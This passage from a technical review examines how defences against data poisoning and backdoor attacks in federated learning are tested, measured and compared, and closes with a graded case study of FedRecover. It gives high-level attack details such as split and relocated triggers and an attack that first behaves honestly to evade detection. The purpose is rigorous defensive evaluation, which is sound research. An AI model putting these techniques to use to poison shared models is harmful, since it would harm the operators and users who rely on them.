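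4. **Search for the most harmful update that passes.** It helps to switch on one step of the defence at a time, to find out which step stops the attack. The search should aim to damage the final model, since an update can pass every check and be harmless.

5. **Tune the attack for each setting.** Lian and colleagues first let malicious clients make two passes over their data on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, because that was enough for the whole trigger. On small convolutional networks, the split trigger then trailed by up to 56 percentage points. When they tuned both attacks equally, both worked best with six passes, and the split trigger did at least as well. Had the split trigger been the test of a new defence, the wrong number of passes could have made the defence look effective.

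6. **Vary the attacker's knowledge and numbers.** Start with full knowledge and many clients, then reduce each separately. The results show where the defence begins to work.

7. **Add published attacks and report the worst result.** Include strong recent attacks of different kinds and a few simple ones. An average over all of them would hide the failure that matters, as FLAME's row in the XFED table shows.

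Ideally, someone who did not design the defence would repeat the search. Publishing the code makes this much easier, and about 80% of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed published theirs.

### Signs that the attack was too weak

A reader can often spot a weak test from the published numbers, for example when an attacker with more information does less damage. Yang and colleagues tested centred clipping, which in their version works like norm clipping, on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of clients malicious. An attacker who knew the length limit and kept updates within it reduced accuracy from 84% to 40%, while one who ignored the limit and sent much longer updates reduced it to 10%. This may be because the longer updates still pointed almost entirely in the harmful direction after clipping, while the shorter ones kept a larger honest component. An attacker who knows the limit can also ignore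 it, so the 40% result came from a poor choice of attack.

Damage should also grow with the number of attackers. In Fang and Chen's results for Bulyan on CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds, the attack succeeded on 37% of triggered images with four malicious clients, 17% with six and 99% with eight. The dip at six suggests that the attack was badly tuned for that case or that results vary a lot between runs, so the 17% is not good evidence that Bulyan worked.

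The share of malicious updates that the server accepts is also informative. In Lian and colleagues' tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, MultiKrum accepted only about 1% of them. This shows that MultiKrum recognises the attack tested, but provides almost no evidence about attacks whose updates it accepts.

Some papers omit details needed to judge the attack's strength. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that use DBA as a test or a baseline. Four do not report how many clients carried out the attack, and eight do not say whether those clients took part in every round or only when randomly selected. None of the 15 tested whether a single piece of the trigger still worked after the defence, although models trained on separate pieces often respond to one piece alone. DBA's usual layout, with the pieces close together, was also weak. On CIFAR-10, moving the pieces to the corners of the image raised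 the attack's success rate 100 rounds after the attack ended by 28.5 points.

A final check is to give the attacker more than half of the clients. No defence that relies only on clients' updates can then guarantee a good model. If accuracy stays high with 60% of clients malicious, the most likely explanation is a weak attack. Defences with their own trusted data, such as FLTrust, are exceptions because they may survive a malicious majority.

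## Measuring and comparing results

An experiment with a strong attack can still mislead if researchers report the wrong number. A run of 300 rounds produces 300 models, each with an accuracy for every class and every client, and most papers reduce these results to one or two numbers.

### What the common measures leave out

The table lists the main measures apart from certified accuracy, which depends on a proof as well as a test.

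| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | Share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right when every client is honest | Everything about attacks |
| Accuracy under attack | The same share when some clients are malicious | How much of the loss comes from the defence itself |
| Attack success rate | Share of backdoored inputs that get the attacker's chosen answer | Inputs that the trigger would have changed without any poisoning |
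| False negative rate | Share of malicious clients that the server fails to flag | How much harm those clients do |
| False positive rate | Share of honest clients that the server wrongly flags | Whose data the model loses |
| Per-class or per-client accuracy | Accuracy on one class, or on one client's data | Chance variation, if there are few test inputs |
| Cost | Extra computing time, memory and communication | How fast it grows with the number of clients |

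A researcher needs at least four runs to measure what a defence contributes: plain averaging and the defence, each with and without the attack. Reporting only the fall in accuracy under attack can make a defence look better than it is if the defence already lowers accuracy when there is no attack. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, for example, Krum was about 40 points less accurate than plain averaging, so an attack could not reduce its accuracy by as much. Dao and colleagues therefore also train a model from scratch with each defence while every client is honest. Abad and colleagues surveyed papers on backdoor defences and found that many do not adequately report how the defence behaves without an attack or how much computation it needs.

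Attack success rates need a baseline too. The backdoor attack IBA optimises its trigger against the shared model, and Dao and colleagues found that the trigger already worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any malicious client had poisoned the model's training. A defence that blocked every malicious update would still show a success rate of about 60%. The robust learning rate, one of the defences they tested, reverses the change to a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. IBA's success rate against this defence was 60.8% at the end of the attack period, so by then the defence may have removed nearly all the effect of the poisoning.

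The computation a defence needs can rise quickly with the number of clients. Krum compares every pair of updates, which means 45 comparisons for ten clients but almost 500,000 for 1,000 clients, each covering all the model's parameters. Dao and colleagues report in a later version of their work that some defences add heavy computation or severely reduce accuracy. Most of the backdoor attacks also needed so much extra training that a server could hinder them by setting a time limit for updates.

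### Counting missed attackers and false alarms

Papers on detection often report recall and precision. Recall is the share of malicious updates that the server flags, or one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious. A detector can score well on either measure and still be useless.

In Dao and colleagues' tests, BackdoorIndicator flagged every malicious client when the attack split its trigger among the attackers (100% recall), but only 13.7% of the clients it flagged were malicious (its precision). The server selected 10 of 100 clients per round, and in rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of the selected clients would be malicious on average. Flagging every selected client would therefore have given about the same recall and precision.

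MultiKrum did best, with precision and recall both above 80%. It had an advantage, because Dao and colleagues assumed that the server was given the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would have to estimate. MultiKrum removed exactly that many updates, which makes precision and recall equal by definition.

Detecting most malicious updates doesn't guarantee a clean model. MultiKrum caught 82% of the malicious updates in the IBA attack, and the trigger still worked on every test image. Part of that success would have occurred without poisoning, as explained above. But MultiKrum also caught 84% of the malicious updates in the A3FL attack, which still succeeded on 60.5% of images. Detection rates help explain why a defence works or fails, but they can't replace testing the final model.

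### Accuracy for each class and client

An average over all test inputs gives most weight to the most common class. The effect is clear in the experiment by Khan and colleagues described earlier, which kept only a tenth of the images in nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

| | Balanced data, overall accuracy | Imbalanced data, overall accuracy | Imbalanced data, mean of the ten class accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
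| Without attack | 70.82% | 68% | 52% |
| Under attack | 42.66% | 48% | 27% |

The model trained on imbalanced data had higher overall accuracy under attack, at 48% compared to 42.66%, but its mean per-class accuracy was only 27%. Images from the full class made up about half of the test set, and the model still classified them fairly accurately, which hid the poor results on the other nine classes.

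The imbalanced model lost 29% of its original overall accuracy and 48% of its mean per-class accuracy, while the balanced model lost 40% on both measures. In percentage points, however, the balanced model's accuracy fell by 28 and the imbalanced model's mean per-class accuracy by 25. A paper should give accuracy before and after the attack so that readers can compare both relative and absolute losses.

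The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. If the test set had the same ten-to-one imbalance as the training data, the class accuracies give the published overall accuracy of 68% without an attack, but about 45% under attack instead of the published 48%. This discrepancy is too small to affect the contrast with 27%.

Accuracy can differ between clients for similar reasons. Khan and colleagues trained a model on the handwriting of 300 FEMNIST writers, again with the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 82% without an attack and 66% under attack. Accuracy for individual writers varied widely in both cases. Without an attack it was spread around the overall figure, but under attack most writers fell below it, so the 66% overstated a typical writer's accuracy. Only two of the 50 papers in their survey report results for individual clients.

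Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because each writer has few test images. If every writer had a true accuracy of 82% and 20 test images, the measured accuracies would still have a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points, and some of the 300 writers would probably score below 60%. Before concluding that a defence is unfair to certain clients, researchers should check that the same clients do badly in repeated runs. They can then report the median client and the worst tenth, which are less sensitive to chance than the single worst client.

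### Which round to report

Many papers on backdoors give the attack success rate after the last round only. Chen and colleagues object that learning the backdoor often conflicts with learning the main task, so the success rate can swing from one round to the next. They propose averaging it over the last tenth of the rounds and reporting how much it varies. If $a_t$ is the success rate after round $t$, and $m$ is a tenth of the total number of rounds $T$, the two measures are

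$$\mu=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}a_t,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=T-m+1}^{T}(a_t-\mu)^2}$$

Chen and colleagues call $s$ the variance, but it is a standard deviation. Their printed formulas also sum over one more round than they divide by. Taken literally, they would give a score of 110% to an attack that always succeeded in a 100-round run. The version above corrects this.

The following invented series shows how the last round can mislead. It gives the attack success rate under two defences in the last ten of 100 rounds.

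| Round | 91 | 92 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 12% | 8% | 15% | 10% | 9% | 14% | 11% | 7% | 10% | 94% | 19% | 25 points |
| Defence B | 88% | 91% | 85% | 90% | 87% | 92% | 89% | 86% | 90% | 12% | 81% | 23 points |

B looks far better than A at round 100 alone, although it was worse in each of the previous nine rounds. The means rank them correctly, and the large standard deviations are a reason to look at the whole series.

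Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to untargeted poisoning by averaging the accuracy gap between a poisoned run and a clean one. For backdoors, they also report ordinary accuracy over the same rounds, because an attack that lowers it is easier to notice.

An average over the last tenth of the rounds can still be low if the defence failed badly earlier in training. Dao and colleagues tested the robust learning rate against a fixed trigger on CIFAR-10 and measured an average attack success rate of 11.3% over the last 30 of 300 rounds of attack. But the backdoor worked on every triggered image in at least one round, and its success rate was above 50% in 97 rounds after the attack ended (its "lifespan"). A company that sent each new model straight to phones would have given some users a model with a working backdoor.

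Ranking defences by the backdoor's lifespan can also reverse their order. With the same trigger, the backdoor was more successful at the end of the attack under the trimmed mean than under plain averaging, but its lifespan was only 20 rounds, compared with 263 under plain averaging. The trimmed mean may not fully explain the faster recovery, since Dao and colleagues also found that a model both learns and forgets a backdoor faster when the server takes larger steps.

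### How much of a difference is chance

A measured accuracy depends on which images happen to be in the test set. With $N$ test images and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error from this source is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error of an accuracy of 70% measured on 10,000 images is about 0.46 percentage points. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 all have test sets of this size, so a difference of five points between two trained models is very unlikely to come from the choice of test images.

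Backdoor tests may use far fewer images. In Dao and colleagues' FEMNIST results for the backdoor on rare inputs, the highest success rate under each of the eight aggregation rules is a whole-number percentage, which suggests a test set of about 100 images. With a test set that size and a success rate of 90%, the standard error would be three percentage points, so the five-point gap reported earlier between Krum and plain averaging could be due to chance.

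Testing on more images does not reduce variation between training runs. Runs may differ in their initial parameters, how the data is divided, which clients are malicious and in which rounds those clients are selected. Researchers control these choices with a random seed, a number they can reuse to repeat a run exactly or change to start a new one.

Random variation can be large even in much simpler experiments. Carlini's *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* examined DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences on adversarial examples. DEEPSEC's paper gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its code for one attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If each run used 1,000 images, the choice of images alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points.

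With a standard deviation of 6.8 points between runs, researchers would need about 15 runs of each defence before a five-point difference reached two standard errors. They can often use fewer if they test every defence with the same set of seeds, so that the data splits and malicious clients are the same for each. The standard deviation over the last tenth of rounds doesn't measure variation between runs, because all those rounds belong to one run.

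Repeating experiments takes a lot of computation. Trying every pair of methods in BackFed on one dataset takes 238 runs with one seed and 1,190 with five. A researcher with limited computing time could first run everything once and then repeat the comparisons that support the paper's main claims.

### The worst attack matters more than the average

DEEPSEC ranked a defence called NAT first on CIFAR-10 because it had the highest average accuracy across all the attacks tested. Carlini objected that security depends on the most effective attack, and that stronger attacks had already shown NAT to be less robust than a rival defence. An attacker who can try several methods will use the one that works, whereas an average over attacks would be meaningful if attackers chose their methods at random.

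The same problem arises in federated learning. The next table uses Dao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 for five backdoor attacks that lasted 300 rounds. The first two columns of figures are based on the success rate over the last 30 rounds of each attack.

| Aggregation rule | Average over the five attacks | Most successful attack | Highest rate in any round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 67.9% | 100% | 100% |
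| Norm clipping | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 34.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Robust learning rate | 32.6% | 64.5% | 100% |

Krum and the robust learning rate have almost the same average, but their worst results differ by more than 35 points. The last column is a reason to distrust both.

The worst result should be taken over attacks within one threat model. DEEPSEC averaged over attacks that may change an image in quite different ways, and Carlini considers such an average uninformative. It is also unfair to count a failure outside a defence's stated threat model against its original claim, and researchers who change the threat model should say so. For example, BackFed's test shows how FLDetector would perform for phones, but not for hospitals that take part in every round.

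Picking the worst of several results also increases the effect of chance. Suppose ten attacks all have a true success rate of 30%, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The highest of the ten measured rates will then average about 40%. Repeating the apparently worst attack with new seeds gives a fairer estimate.

### What shared benchmark suites add

A benchmark suite provides attacks, defences, datasets and measures in one piece of software, so researchers can compare methods under the same conditions. BackFed covers only backdoors. *Blades* (Li, Ju and Zhang, 2023) covers Byzantine attacks and defences, and has two built-in ways to divide data unevenly among clients. FLPoison includes backdoors and other kinds of data poisoning. Chen and colleagues built TFLlib to test attacks under practical conditions, but have so far published results only for backdoors.

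BackFed's main finding is that none of the defences tested reliably stops attacks with optimised triggers. Its results also depend heavily on the timing of the attack. With Krum on CIFAR-10, a fixed-trigger attack lasting 300 rounds succeeded on 5.1% of images, while a boosted attack in a single round succeeded on 75.8%. Dao and colleagues explain that the boosted updates lie close to one another, which leads Krum to select one of them. Norm clipping showed the opposite pattern, with rates of 48.9% and 0%, so a paper that tested only one of these attacks could recommend either defence, depending on which attack it chose.

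A common set-up can also help explain why papers disagree. In BackFed, splitting a trigger among the attackers worked less well than giving them all the whole trigger, which contradicts the paper that introduced the split. The original experiments had all the attackers take part in the same rounds, while BackFed selected them at random. When BackFed restored the original condition, the split trigger became more effective. BackFed also found that Neurotoxin and Chameleon, two attacks designed to keep working after the attackers leave, depend on whether the malicious clients share one dataset.

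### Errors in the code

Dao and colleagues found mistakes in the official code for several attacks. Most of the attacks add the trigger after the program has rescaled the image, although a real attacker would have to add it to the original image. The code for 3DFed contains a faulty version of DeepSight, a defence the attack is meant to beat, and the fault makes DeepSight much worse at detecting malicious updates. Neurotoxin's code uses the same poisoned data for training and testing. In the later version of their paper, they conclude that such bugs made several attacks look stronger than they were.

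One correction that Dao and colleagues made to A3FL's code is right only if the code scales pixels to between 0 and 1. The code lets altered pixel values range from −2 to 2, which they call impossible because valid inputs lie between 0 and 1. The attack became much weaker when they narrowed the range. But many programs instead subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, which gives CIFAR-10 pixels values from about −2 to 2. Limiting those values to between 0 and 1 would weaken the attack artificially, so anyone who repeats the test should check which scaling the code uses at that point.

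Reimplementing attacks and defences for a suite can introduce errors. Carlini checked four attacks and one defence in the DEEPSEC suite and found at least one significant flaw in each. DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for one attack, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC also computed one attack's success rate from 134 images and another's from 1,000, which made the weaker attack look stronger.

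Errors in a suite can do more harm than errors in a single paper because many researchers rely on the same code. Before using a suite's version of a method, they can run it in the original paper's setting and compare the results with the paper's. If the results differ, researchers need to find out which code is wrong, since the bug may be in the original.

### When the suite becomes the target

When the set of attacks is fixed, designers can also adjust a defence's thresholds until every attack in the set fails, without making it any harder to find a new attack that works. The defence's score would improve while its true worst case stayed the same. Dao and colleagues advise that future defences should focus specifically on optimised attacks such as IBA and A3FL. These attacks are important, but a defence tuned against those two may not stop a new one.

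Suite maintainers can reduce this risk by adding new attacks regularly and keeping some of them private until designers have submitted their defences. Designers can choose their settings using one group of attacks and report results on another. Evaluating a new defence still requires an adaptive attack, because a suite written before the defence existed cannot contain an attack made for it.

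## Grading the evidence for one defence: the case of FedRecover

FedRecover repairs a shared model after the server has identified the malicious clients. Training a new model from scratch without those clients would require the honest clients to repeat all their work. *FedRecover* (2022), by Xiaoyu Cao and three colleagues, proposed a method that requires less of that work. The paper includes a theorem and favourable experiments, and several other groups have since tested the method.

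### How the repair works

During the original training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update from each round. Once a detector has flagged the malicious clients, the server returns to the initial model and reruns the training without them. In most rounds it doesn't contact the remaining clients. Instead, it estimates the update that client $i$ would have sent:

$$\hat g_t^i = \bar g_t^i + \tilde H_t^i\,(\hat w_t - \bar w_t)$$

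Here $\bar w_t$ and $\bar g_t^i$ are the stored model and update from round $t$, $\hat w_t$ is the model recovered so far, and $\tilde H_t^i$ approximates the curvature of the client's loss. FLDetector uses a similar relation to compare two successive rounds, whereas FedRecover compares the same round in two training runs.

Suppose a client's loss is $(w-1)^2$, so its gradient is $2(w-1)$ and its curvature is 2. If the stored model was 3, the client sent a gradient of 4. If the recovered model is 2, the estimate is $4 + 2(2-3) = 2$, which matches the true gradient exactly because the curvature is the same everywhere. In a neural network the curvature varies, so the estimate tends to get worse as the recovered model moves away from the stored one.

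Errors can build up over many rounds, so the server asks for exact updates at certain times. The default settings are:

- in the first 20 rounds (the warm-up)
- in every tenth round after that
- whenever an estimated update contains an abnormally large value, in which case the server asks only that client
- in the last five rounds.

The scheduled requests take up 222 rounds in a run of 2,000, so each client does up to 89% less work than in full retraining.

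### What the theorem covers

The theorem limits the distance between the recovered model $\hat w_t$ and the model $w_t$ that retraining from scratch would produce:

$$\lVert\hat w_t-w_t\rVert \le q^t\lVert\hat w_0-w_0\rVert+\frac{1-q^t}{1-q}\,\eta M,\qquad q=\sqrt{1-\eta\mu}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $M$ is an upper limit on the error of any estimated update. With more rounds the first term vanishes, and the second approaches a value no greater than $2M/\mu$.

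The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, that updates are combined by plain averaging, and that every malicious client is detected. Cao's team acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for neural networks. The proof also covers only a version of FedRecover that never checks for abnormally large estimates. In the team's test on MNIST, leaving out that check raised the error rate from 7% to 26%.

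The theorem assumes that $M$ is finite but does not show that it is small. The bound also doesn't depend on how often the server requests exact updates, so an operator can't use it to choose a schedule. Cao's team assume $M=0$ when they describe a trade-off in which the distance shrinks exponentially as clients do more work. If $M=0$, the estimates are perfect and the server doesn't need exact updates.

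One step of the printed proof uses an inequality that is false when, for example, two equally weighted clients have identical gradient differences. The convexity of the squared norm gives a valid replacement under the same limit on the learning rate, so the theorem still holds.

### What the original tests showed

Cao's team tested FedRecover on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, shopping records and motion data from 30 smartphone users. They used three aggregation rules, an untargeted attack and a backdoor attack, usually with 20% of clients malicious. FedRecover was about as accurate as retraining. In one MNIST test with the trimmed mean and 40 malicious clients out of 100, a backdoor worked on every triggered image before recovery and on 1% of them afterwards. The clients did 88% less work than in retraining.

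To test whether the estimates were necessary, Cao's team also ran only the rounds with exact updates. After the untargeted attack on MNIST, the error rate without estimates was 52% to 67%, compared with 5% to 8% for FedRecover. The estimates therefore helped in this set-up, but training was slow. Each client took a single small step per round, so about 220 rounds were too few to train the model.

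In another experiment in the same paper, clients took 50 local steps per round when retraining. This required 35% less communication than FedRecover, but more than 30 times as much computation by the clients. FedRecover's advantage therefore depends partly on how the clients train and whether communication or computation matters more to them.

### Results on harder data

Khan and colleagues (2023) could not obtain FedRecover's code, so they wrote their own version. On MNIST, it raised accuracy from 80% after the attack to 91%, compared with 92% without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy from 64% to 72.7%, compared with 75.2%. These figures broadly match the original results, which suggests that the new code worked. But recovery fell 11 percentage points short on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10.

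The 11-point gap depends on the settings. The introduction to the 2023 paper gives 75% after recovery on FEMNIST, seven points below the 82% baseline. Warm-up length may explain the difference. Shortening the warm-up from 20 rounds to ten lowered accuracy from 75% to 72%, and the group's 2025 survey used ten rounds in its main comparison.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of harder data, because Khan and colleagues used FedSGD for the two easy datasets and FedAvg for the other two. However, estimation errors clearly contributed to the shortfall. Even when nobody attacked the original training, FedRecover reached only 79% on FEMNIST instead of 82%, and 61% on CIFAR-10 instead of 66%.

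Fashion-MNIST also became difficult when the clients' data differed more. The next table shows accuracy in a separate 500-round FedSGD experiment by Khan and colleagues.

| Split of Fashion-MNIST | Retrained from scratch | Poisoned model | After FedRecover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-based, bias 0.3 | 85.2% | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| Group-based, bias 0.7 | 85.2% | 61.1% | 72.6% |
| Group-based, bias 1.0 | 84.6% | 35.8% | 46.9% |
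| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.7$ | 84.7% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.3$ | 85.0% | 73.7% | 71.7% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that FedRecover generally works well when heterogeneity is low. Their figures don't support this, because in three of the five rows the recovered model was less accurate than the poisoned one. At a bias of 1.0, recovery improved accuracy but left it almost 38 points below that of retraining.

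### Retraining at the same cost

A fair test compares FedRecover with retraining that uses the same number of exact updates. On FEMNIST with FedAvg, Khan and colleagues found that 40 rounds of retraining reached about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover reached about 76% with the same amount of communication. FedRecover's model had reached 73% by the end of the 20-round warm-up, so the remaining 180 rounds of recovery added only about three points.

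More frequent corrections raised FedRecover's accuracy to 81% but required about 85 rounds of exact updates. Retraining for 85 rounds did at least as well. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with FedAvg, both methods recovered fully. This contradicts the finding by Cao's team that the estimates were essential, probably because FedAvg learns much more in each round.

FedRecover also needs a lot of storage, which grows with the number of clients, rounds and model parameters. Both groups report needing up to about 200 GB; Khan and colleagues' figure is for MNIST. Cao's team estimate 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds with a small image network, and consider this acceptable for a data centre. The server must keep each client's individual updates, so it can't use basic secure aggregation, and anyone who later broke into the server could read those updates.

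Khan and colleagues consider FedRecover incompatible with cross-device training, because a phone that rarely takes part leaves too little history. Cao's team say that it also works when the server selects only some clients, but their description and experiments assume that every client takes part. Neither group tested it with many clients that take part only occasionally.

### When the detector makes mistakes

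FedRecover relies on a separate detector to identify malicious clients. On MNIST, Cao's team found that FedRecover's results usually stayed close to those of retraining, even when the detector missed up to half of the malicious clients. On FEMNIST, Khan and colleagues assumed that the detector missed 30% of the malicious clients and wrongly removed 30% of the honest ones. Accuracy after recovery was 67%, compared with 82% without an attack.

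Detection errors explain only part of this 15-point gap. Accuracy was about 72% even with no attack during recovery and the same ten-round warm-up. The 82% baseline also came from training without attackers, whereas 18 malicious clients remained among the 186 in the recovery. Retraining with the same 186 clients would have been a fairer comparison.

When both error rates were 50%, accuracy was 59%. The detector left 120 honest and 30 malicious clients, so the malicious share was 20%, the same as before detection.

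Cao's team also tested an adaptive backdoor attack in which the undetected clients boosted their updates further, but it had little effect. They did not design a new untargeted attack, arguing that the existing one was already optimal during recovery. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed that a better one exists in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*. Their attackers behave honestly during the original training to avoid detection, then try to pull the recovered model back towards the poisoned one when the server asks for exact updates.

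On MNIST, this attack left FedRecover with an error rate of 23% to 39%, depending on the aggregation rule, compared with 5% to 15% when nobody attacked the recovery. The attacker needed many clients, though. The server had removed 20 of the original 100, and 16 of the remaining 80 were malicious.

### Other tests and later work

Two other groups compared FedRecover with their own methods. In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used MNIST with IID data and FedAvg. After an untargeted attack, FedRecover reached 92.7% accuracy, while retraining reached 97.8%. After a backdoor attack, it reduced the attack's success rate to 0.5%, but ordinary accuracy was only 90.4%. FedRecover took 790 seconds to recover from the untargeted attack, almost twice as long as retraining.

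Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, also found that a FedRecover round took longer than a retraining round on all three of their datasets. On MNIST, a FedRecover round took 2.67 seconds and a retraining round took 1.47 seconds. These times are consistent with the claim that FedRecover saves work for clients, because it shifts work to the server. Both groups also had an interest in showing that their own method was better. Zhao and colleagues used FedRecover's default settings without tuning them for the new set-up.

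Cao's team do not appear to have published a reply to these re-evaluations. Their paper left to future work an important test against an attack designed to target training, detection and recovery together. Wang and colleagues propose a modified method that checks each estimate against the client's past updates. It withstood their attack, but they tested it only on MNIST. Its theorem has the same bound and also requires a strongly convex loss.

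### Grading the claims

| Claim about FedRecover | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The recovered model stays close to a retrained one | Proved under narrow premises | Convex loss, accurate estimates and perfect detection |
| It removes a backdoor if the server has removed every attacker | Well supported on MNIST | Three groups found success rates of about 1% or less |
| It restores nearly all the lost accuracy | Holds only on easy data, and not always there | Large gaps on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, and on some splits of Fashion-MNIST |
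| It costs clients less than retraining | Supported for FedSGD, doubtful for FedAvg | Retraining did as well or better with equal communication |
| It tolerates undetected attackers | Contradicted | The attack by Wang and colleagues succeeded even on MNIST |
| It works for phones that rarely take part | Untested | The experiments used clients with a full history |
| It withstands an attack on the whole process | Untested | The re-evaluations assumed the detector's results |

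An operator who uses FedAvg should therefore retrain from scratch unless a test on similar data shows that FedRecover does better with the same amount of computation. FedRecover may still be useful when training takes thousands of rounds, the same clients always take part and their computing time is expensive.

### A checklist for reading a defence paper

1. **Does the proof cover the version tested?** FedRecover's theorem leaves out a check that reduced the error rate on MNIST from 26% to 7%.
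2. **Which data support each claim?** Cao's team used four datasets for their main comparison, but mostly MNIST to study detection errors and heterogeneous data.
3. **Does the defence beat a simple alternative at equal cost?** On FEMNIST, 40 rounds of retraining were about four points better than FedRecover.
4. **Is the result better than doing nothing?** On three splits of Fashion-MNIST, the recovered model was less accurate than the poisoned one.
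5. **What else has to work?** FedRecover needs a good detector, and the original paper assumed perfect detection in most tests.
6. **Has anyone else tried to break it?** Wang and colleagues found a stronger attack than the one Cao's team had called optimal.
7. **Can the real system provide what the defence needs?** FedRecover requires every client's past updates, which a server using secure aggregation never sees.
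8. **Are the critics' tests fair?** Khan and colleagues' 11-point gap on FEMNIST came from a short warm-up, and a longer one reduced it.
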